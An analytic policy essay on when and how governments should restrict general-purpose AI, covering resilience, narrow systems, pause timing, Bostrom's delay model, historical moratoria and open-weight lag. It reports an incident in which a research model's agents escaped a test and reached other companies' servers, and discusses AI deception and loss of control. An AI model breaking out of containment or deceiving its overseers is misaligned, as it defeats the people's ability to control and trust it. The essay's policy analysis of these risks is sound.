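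Defenders also adopted the attackers' tools. A fuzzer, for example, feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see which ones make it fail. Such tools have long found far more flaws than a person could. Although anyone can download them, they helped defenders more than attackers, partly because a company can examine its own software far more closely than an outsider can. Kapoor and Narayanan regard language models as a continuation of this trend. They concede that the earlier transition was painful, with 15-year-olds able to knock major websites offline, and that hospitals, schools, power grids and small government agencies are now at real risk.

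Proposed defences against biological attacks include better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and tests in which trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help and report any gaps in the defences. These measures would also work against an attacker who used no AI, and they don't depend on a single barrier. Nonproliferation, which limits who can build or obtain powerful models, could fail all at once if a discovery made such models cheap to train.

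Resilience has some of the features that Kapoor and Narayanan dislike. Mandatory DNA screening burdens companies that have done nothing wrong, because of attacks that mostly haven't happened. Kapoor and Narayanan could fairly answer that screening an order costs little and leaves legitimate customers free to buy. But resilience also moves much of the cost from AI companies to taxpayers, hospitals and small businesses. They think resilience would still be far less burdensome than strict nonproliferation, though they don't estimate the cost of either.

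The larger difficulty is that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a ban needs only one decision. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government isn't known for its competence at this, and they see little concrete federal action so far. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that Washington keeps using laws written for other purposes and industries, and that each workaround makes the next problem harder to solve. The use of export controls against Anthropic fits this description well. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to rebuild the regulatory system and create an expert agency.

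Normal lawmaking can produce strict measures too. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that proposals unveiled in California in November included emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories. If the legislature passed these proposals, they would satisfy Kapoor and Narayanan's concern about democratic process and still be among the strictest AI rules in the United States.

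Governments can combine approaches. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that limits on access may help in the short run. A month's delay is easier to justify if hospitals use it to fix their software, because a delay that nobody uses mostly postpones the attack.

### Does resilience help against loss of control?

The 2026 essay is about misuse, so its case for resilience doesn't settle what to do about an AI system that acts against its developer's wishes. In the 2025 essay, which does address this, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they consider. By "speculative" they mean that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, and that research could reveal the answer. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in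 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. By contrast, more observation won't reveal whether a nuclear war is coming.

"AI as Normal Technology" bases its optimism mainly on how organisations adopt technology. Its example is a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its owners will switch it off and redesign it. A system has to behave well in small jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. A clever system might pretend to behave, but the paper treats deception as an engineering problem and says AI can also help detect it. For problems these checks miss, it relies on the same defences as for misuse, such as better cybersecurity and stronger infrastructure.

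The Hugging Face breach partly supports them. A rogue agent needs many of the things a human hacker needs, such as unpatched servers and stolen passwords, so the same defences work against both. OpenAI's defences had failed, but Hugging Face shut the agents out six days before OpenAI's own alert.

But the breach also undermines an important assumption in the 2025 essay, that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI rather than while they develop it. OpenAI's research model reached other companies' servers during a test, before anyone could use smaller jobs to judge whether to trust it.

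Resilience also works best when society can survive the first failure and learn from it. People defending the internet learned from years of worms. If a system could copy itself faster than people could remove it, they might not get a second attempt. No current system is known to be able to do this on a large scale, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, isn't a coherent idea. If they are right, resilience may be enough.

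The two approaches sometimes conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor divide resilience into four groups of policies:

- protecting democratic foundations, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity to respond, through research, transparency and technical experts in government
- measures such as early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers
- spreading AI more widely, through competition, open models and a larger number of regulators

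They think the first three groups would help whatever happens, but they acknowledge that spreading AI more widely might make a superintelligence harder to control. They still cautiously recommend it, along with readiness to change course. This is reasonable for competition policy, which a government can reverse, but less convincing for published weights, which nobody can recall if the evidence changes.

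Restrictions can also increase the danger. If only a few companies are allowed to build strong models, many applications will depend on the same ones, and an attacker who finds a flaw in a model can exploit it in every application that uses it. Worms once spread in a similar way through computers that all ran Windows. Fewer outside researchers would also have the access they need to study how the models fail.

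Other researchers are trying to prepare for loss of control directly. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a matter of degree and offers tools that policymakers can use now. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) focuses on indications and warning. Such preparation is most useful in milder cases, where an agent escapes but people can still find it and shut it down. Most of the protection against a system that people could no longer stop would have to come before they lost control of it.

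### What could narrow systems provide instead?

We lose less by restricting general models if narrow systems can provide most of the same benefits. The best evidence that they sometimes can comes from medicine.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., January 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. False alarms were no more common. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common, but this difference wasn't statistically significant, so the trial doesn't establish that the women were better off in the long run. Interim results had also shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to ecancer (January 2026).

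Hardly any proposal for general-purpose AI would have delayed this software, which has only one job.

Drug design is a similar case. Insilico Medicine used specialised software to choose a target protein and design a molecule against it, which produced rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (Insilico Medicine, September 2026) announced the start of a Phase 3 trial, the last stage before a company normally seeks approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. A one-year pause on training general models would do little to delay this drug, because most of the remaining time will be spent testing it in patients. The pause might delay an unknown number of later drugs that general models could help discover.

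Narrow medical systems can also fail badly. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay describes a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what the doctor already knew.

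Mathematics is a much harder case for relying on narrow systems. In 2024, specialised systems from Google DeepMind solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and general models solved five the next year. Retraction Watch (October 2026) reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz (October 2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them, across many branches of mathematics. No collection of narrow tools has done anything similar.

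A rule on public release wouldn't have prevented the results, because the model was unreleased, but a low cap on training probably would have. Mathematics makes it unusually easy to benefit from a model without trusting it. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. A developer could keep such a model isolated and publish only the proofs. That wouldn't work for a customer who wants an agent to answer email or run a business.

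### A preference for narrow tools in policing

Many jobs fall between reading a breast scan and proving a theorem. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, consider British police forces, which want AI to summarise witness statements, draft reports and sort incoming cases. They recommend a narrow tool wherever one can do the job and the force has the data, methods and expertise to build it. They expect that forces will often lack these. A force should then record why it isn't using a narrow tool, to ensure that it adopts a general model out of need and not just because a prompt is cheaper than a development project.

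They also want police forces to pause operational use of general models until researchers can test them properly on particular police tasks. The usual safeguard is to have an officer check the output, but they think that checking a general model's output undoes the work it was meant to save. A narrow system might give an officer a risk score with a known error rate, which the officer can weigh against other facts. A general model might write a two-page summary of a long case file, and the officer would have to read the file to find out whether the summary left out something important.

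This is also a problem for people who prefer rules on uses. Wang et al. and Howell want regulators to concentrate on applications, but regulators still need a way to tell whether a general model is good enough for an application. Relins and Birks think nobody has one yet for police work. They may be too pessimistic about simple jobs such as transcription, where a force could check a sample of transcripts against recordings. Their doubts are more convincing for open-ended analysis, where experts may disagree about what a good answer looks like.

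Under this definition, many products that companies sell for one task would not count as narrow. A product that contains a general model counts as general, however specialised its use. So does a chain of programs in which a general model does a single step, such as extracting facts from a statement for a narrow risk score.

A pause of this kind is precautionary but leaves developers free to train models and other people free to use them. It would still have a cost. A British government review estimated that fully digitising public services, with AI as a central part, could save more than £45 billion a year. Policing accounts for only some of that, and not all digitisation needs general models. The pause wouldn't prevent an accident at an AI company, so it can complement rules on development but not replace them.

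Arbel and colleagues answer the worry about lost benefits mainly by pointing out that regulation needn't mean a ban, and that later generations can speed up development if they judge it safer. But speeding up later wouldn't help a patient who dies during the delay. They also suggest relaxing the rules in an emergency, such as an approaching asteroid or an exceptionally lethal pandemic, but this would work only if developers could build what was needed in time.

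### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much freedom people should give up to avoid a danger that others consider imaginary. But much of it is about facts that researchers could investigate.

People who want to regulate how AI is used expect most serious harm to come from what customers do with finished models. The incidents of 2026 are evidence against this, but they did little damage, and the companies had not taken some obvious precautions. A security rule may be enough if agents almost never break out when developers isolate and monitor them properly, but the case for stopping some training runs becomes stronger if they keep breaking out.

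Supporters of resilience expect defenders to keep pace with attackers. Large technology companies can afford good security, so evidence from them won't show whether other defenders can keep up. A much better test would be to compare how long a small hospital takes to install a fix with how long an AI agent takes to exploit the flaw.

The dispute over loss of control is about whether a system could become so capable that people couldn't recover from its first serious failure. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it, while Arbel and colleagues think the possibility is serious enough to act on now. Recovery from small escapes is only limited evidence, because it can't show what a much more capable system would do.

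How much benefit would be lost depends on how much more the next generation of general models would offer medicine and science than specialised tools and existing models do. The gain may be small for breast screening, but in mathematics it was very large within one year. Nobody has yet measured it for the work that would save the most lives, such as finding the causes of diseases that no drug can treat.

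## When should the measures begin?

Many of the disputed facts about general-purpose AI will become clearer as people build and use more of it. This is a good reason to put off restrictions, but they may be much harder to impose later.

While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't predict how it will affect society. Once they can see its effects, so much else depends on it that change is slow and expensive. *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) calls this the "dilemma of control". For example, American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923. Some doctors objected within two years, but strong evidence that even low levels of lead harm children's brains came only in the 1970s. By then manufacturers had designed engines and refineries around the additive, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars didn't stop until 2021.

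Collingridge advised people to assume that they would make mistakes, and to choose technologies and policies that they could easily correct, because he didn't expect better forecasts to solve the dilemma. Narrow systems are often easy to correct. Michigan, for example, could end MiDAS's automatic decisions without disturbing anything outside one agency. A general model may be part of thousands of other products, so withdrawing it would disrupt them all, and if its weights have been published, nobody can withdraw them.

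Control doesn't always decline with time, though. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that control requires a government to have technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. A serious accident can produce political support within days, and an agency that has watched a technology for several years should regulate it more competently.

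Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for general-purpose AI, whose abilities improve faster than researchers can gather evidence about the risks. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) adds that reducing the risk might be impossible after a sudden leap in abilities.

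The evidence also goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition covers research published before December 2025, when agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported in September that the leading closed models could handle tasks of eight to twelve hours. The twelve-hour figure is for tasks that a model completes only half the time, so comparing the two figures overstates the growth, but it is still large for less than a year.

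### What a year of waiting is worth

Suppose a government is considering a measure that costs $100 million. Officials think there is a 30% chance that evidence gathered over the next year will show that the country needs the measure. If the danger arrives during that year, the country will lose $5 billion that the measure would have saved.

If the government waits, there is a 70% chance that it never has to pay the 100, which saves 70 on average. But it also takes a chance, a, of losing 5,000. Waiting therefore pays only if

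a × 5,000 < 70

The chance that the danger arrives within the year must be below 1.4%. The table shows how this limit moves when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Average saving from waiting | Waiting pays if the chance of arrival is below |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 70 | 1.4% |
| The avoidable loss is only 200 | 70 | 35% |
| Half the time the evidence settles nothing, and the government adopts the measure anyway | 35 | 0.7% |
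| The measure costs 20 a year for five years, and the government can repeal it after one | 20 | 0.4% |

The loss of 200 is closer to the harm from a faulty pricing tool, where people can recover and waiting usually makes sense. The last row matters most for general-purpose AI. If officials can easily lift a measure, starting early risks only the first year's cost, so they need much less evidence to justify it. A rule that makes developers monitor their tests is easy to lift, but a new licensing agency is not, because agencies rarely close.

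Waiting is also useful only if somebody uses the year to gather evidence. A government that postpones a rule on biological risk without funding larger trials with novices will probably know little more at the end.

Nobody has a good estimate of how likely the most serious dangers are to arrive in a given year. People who agree about the total risk can still disagree about timing, because a 5% risk spread evenly over 50 years is 0.1% a year, while the same risk spread over five years is 1% a year. Waiting is the better choice in every row of the table at 0.1% a year, but acting now is better in the last two rows at 1%.

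### Act now, or wait?

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Miotti leads the campaign group ControlAI and published the essay on the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence.

People who want to act now doubt that the evidence will arrive in time or in a form that anyone understands. The Hugging Face breach gives them some support, since OpenAI connected its agents' behaviour to the breach only about eight weeks after the first signs. More capable agents might hide the signs better. But the breach was also a warning, and OpenAI tightened its rules afterwards, so it is some evidence that warnings come before disasters and that companies respond to them. It is weaker evidence about systems good enough at deception to give no warning.

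People who prefer to wait worry that early rules will lock in the wrong target. A law written in early 2023 would probably have focused on the size of training runs and missed much of the later progress from longer reasoning and better tools. This is a strong objection to detailed technical rules, but it has less force against a duty to report accidents, which will still be useful if the methods change.

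Early rules may also protect large companies from new competitors, because legal costs that are minor for a large company could ruin a start-up. Europe's data protection law provides some evidence of this. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and found that a week after enforcement began in 2018, sites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. The sites tended to keep the biggest suppliers, which made the market 17% more concentrated. Most of the effect had disappeared by the end of that year, though it lasted in advertising. AI laws that exempt small developers avoid part of this problem.

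### Triggers agreed in advance

Governments can also decide now what they will do if particular evidence appears. Many companies already make such "if-then" commitments, which require specific safeguards if a model shows a specific dangerous ability. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. The 2025 edition of their report distinguishes frameworks that require action when new evidence of risk appears from those that require evidence of safety before a release. Only the first kind lets a developer release a model when its tests are inconclusive.

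Xavier proposes similar triggers for public institutions that use AI. Independent review, tighter access or suspension would follow automatically if a model gained certain abilities or incidents began to form a pattern. Officials would also review the whole arrangement, including near misses, every three or six months.

Triggers make it harder for people to change their standards after they see a result they dislike. They also let critics of early regulation and people who fear a catastrophe agree on a law, since each side can expect the evidence to support its view. Whether triggers work depends on how well someone can measure what sets them off. For example, METR's estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic is too uncertain to show whether the company has crossed its own threshold for dangerous automation of research, so Anthropic, which makes the decision itself, can defend either answer.

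A trigger must also leave enough time to act. Mozilla estimates that the length of task that leading closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. If a government needs 11 months to write a rule and put it into force, that length will have quadrupled by the time the rule applies. If the government considers models that can handle 40-hour tasks dangerous (an invented figure), it should set its trigger at 10 hours, which at least one model had already passed by September. Legislators can shorten the delay by passing the measure in advance, to take effect when the trigger is reached.

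### Bostrom's late pause

Delay also does harm if AI would save lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal disease, because without superintelligence everyone now alive will die fairly soon.

His first calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence works as intended, he assumes that it reduces everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which is about 0.07%. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy as long as

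(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If success only raised the remaining 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

A government can also launch later, after safety research has lowered the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best delay in years is

t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of catastrophe today, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If research cuts the risk by a share g each year, r is −ln(1 − g). When the formula gives a negative number, launching at once is best. It produces these delays:

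| Risk today | Research cuts it by 1% a year | By 10% | By 50% | By 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 15 months |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 20 months |

Long delays are best only when the risk is high and research lowers it at a moderate pace. If research barely lowers the risk, most people gain little by waiting for it, and if research lowers it very quickly, they don't need to wait long.

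Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help them. He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly fast progress, and then diminishing returns. He therefore recommends an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

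He also finds that a policy that responds to tests does better than any fixed delay, which supports using triggers. The tests in his model are crude. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes each test 80% of the time, so the tests can identify very dangerous systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

These recommendations depend heavily on whose lives count. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, and anyone who thinks human extinction would be worse than the deaths of everyone now alive should wait longer than his tables suggest. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that such an important assumption should have come first and would be a bad basis for public policy. Someone replied that voters and governments usually don't care much about living people in other countries, and care even less about distant generations.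 This is probably true, but it doesn't show that they are right. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Someone who is old or seriously ill has more reason to hurry than a healthy 20-year-old. Bostrom acknowledges that most people would refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. When he accounts for this reluctance, the best delays get longer, though not dramatically.

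Narrow systems could justify a longer wait for superintelligence. Bostrom says that if specialised medical AI were going to cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years. That wait would then lead to about as many deaths as a delay of less than ten years would today.

In Bostrom's model, the risk arises at launch, so a late pause is harder to justify if the danger begins earlier, as it did in the Hugging Face breach.

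### Computing power that builds up during a pause

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, move the work to less careful countries, or exempt the military and so push research towards weapons. He also raises the problem of overhang. If a pause stops companies from training large models but chips and algorithms keep improving, the first models after the pause may suddenly be far more capable than any people have experience with.

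The leap in ability after a pause could be large. The 2025 edition of the safety report estimates that the computation used to train leading models grows about fourfold a year. Suppose that companies keep adding chips at that rate during a two-year pause, and that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. When the pause ends, a company could train a model with the equivalent of 4² × 3² = 144 times as much computation as before. Without the pause, it would have reached that level in two twelvefold increases, with a year between them to find problems.

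This calculation probably exaggerates the leap. Companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training, and algorithms would improve more slowly because researchers learn partly from training large models. Governments could also end a pause gradually, for example by quadrupling the limit on computation every six months and testing the models at each step. Overhang is therefore a good reason to plan the end of a pause before the pause begins, but a weaker reason to reject every pause.

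### Two early restrictions that worked

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that inserted DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

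The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to restart most of the work under safeguards. These were stricter for riskier experiments, which needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside. The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into formal guidelines in 1976. Researchers then tested the feared dangers and found, for example, that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less infectious than the virus itself. The agency relaxed the rules several times from 1979, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. American regulators approved human insulin made by genetically engineered bacteria in 1982.

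The 1970s moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments is the best precedent for a short pause that leads to rules people can later relax. It did little harm, it covered specific experiments, and scientists made good use of the time. But only a small number of laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public grants that the government could withdraw, and hardly any companies stood to lose money. AI companies are in almost the opposite position. The moratorium also did nothing about secret programmes. The Soviet Union was expanding its biological weapons research in the same decade, and later used genetic engineering in it.

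Governments banned blinding laser weapons in October 1995, before any army had used them widely. The danger was close, since a Chinese manufacturer had offered a portable laser for sale that year and the United States had been developing a rifle-mounted one. The ban covers weapons designed to blind people permanently. Armies can still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and damage sensors, even if this sometimes injures eyes.

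The ban on blinding laser weapons has largely held, which counts against the claim that governments can never restrict a weapon before they have seen its effects. However, it avoided Collingridge's dilemma because doctors already knew what a laser does to an eye. It was also easy to accept because armies lost little by giving up one use of lasers while keeping the others. Autonomous weapons offer armies much more, and talks under the same convention have dragged on since 2014. The laser precedent supports early bans on specific abilities with few good uses, such as helping people make pathogens, but gives little support to an early ban on general models, whose dangerous and useful abilities often come from the same training.

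### The pause that nobody took

On 22 March 2023, eight days after the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, asked every AI laboratory in an open letter to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked developers to use the time to write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading company announced a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company that July.

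The catastrophe that some signers feared didn't happen during those six months or the three years that followed. This is only weak evidence that the letter was wrong, because an event with a 5% chance of happening fails to happen 95% of the time. The pause's likely effect is easier to judge. No company released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 before late September 2023, and Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't yet training its successor. The pause might therefore have done little harm, but it might not have delayed much either.

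A six-month pause also looks too short for what the letter wanted. Two years later, most safety frameworks were still voluntary, and companies wrote their own. Researchers in 2023 couldn't have studied failures like those of 2026, because no agents were capable enough to fail in those ways. Still, a pause would have given companies and governments practice at stopping development, which might have been useful later.

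OpenAI's partial pause in 2026 came after the Hugging Face breach had revealed a specific fault. It affected one stage of training and gave staff a definite problem to fix. But it also came after the harm had occurred, whereas the 2023 letter was meant to prevent harm. The letter may still have helped indirectly by drawing attention to the risks, but its effect is very hard to separate from that of ChatGPT.

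### How much time can a delay buy?

A delay that binds only the leading developers lasts until others catch up. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, matter most here.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in days, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first date when a public proprietary model had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December, it was still the best open-weight model but was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

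Other measures mostly give longer gaps:

- Epoch AI finds an average of four months since January 2026 on its general index.
- Mozilla estimates 4.4 months for the length of tasks that models can complete.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer gap for hacking and related skills.
- *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten on private ones.

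The difference between public and private tests suggests that developers of open models tune them to well-known benchmarks, or that test questions leak into their training data. For work unlike any public test, the true gap is probably closer to the higher figures. Companies also have unreleased models, so their laboratories are further ahead than Raschka's figures indicate.

Defenders have roughly the time between the first public model with a dangerous ability and the first one that any criminal can run without supervision. For hacking, that is about half a year, which is enough to repair many important systems if the work starts at once. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, want governments to use such periods to build resilience.

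However, the gap doesn't show how long a pause at the leading companies would last. Developers of open models partly learn from the leaders, sometimes by distilling their models, so they might slow down if the leaders stopped. But a pause wouldn't keep them from reaching a level that the leaders had already made public. If every American company had stopped releasing better models on 1 September, when the best public score was the one Kimi later matched, a Chinese company would have caught up by early November.

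A government could try to preserve the gap by banning open weights. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban wouldn't bind Moonshot, which is a Chinese company.

### Rivalry between the United States and China

Rivalry with China makes a long American pause unattractive to any government that thinks leadership in AI matters for its security, but it doesn't rule out a short one. A company with a lead of a few months can use part of it for extra tests. Bostrom considers this one of the safer kinds of pause because it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. However, close competition leaves no lead to use, so the time for testing may be shortest when it is most needed.

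Bostrom suggests that if the two countries are equally advanced when dangerous systems are near, they might both suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI data centres are idle. Inspectors could confirm this from the centres' electricity use. But companies use many of the same chips to serve customers, so the two governments would have to shut down some popular services or find a way to check only for training.

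Xi and Trump have agreed only on a general principle of human control, which falls far short of inspections. A fixed-length suspension would at least limit what either side risks. If one country secretly kept training through a six-month suspension, it would gain about six months on the other. Under an indefinite ban, its advantage could keep growing until someone discovered the training.
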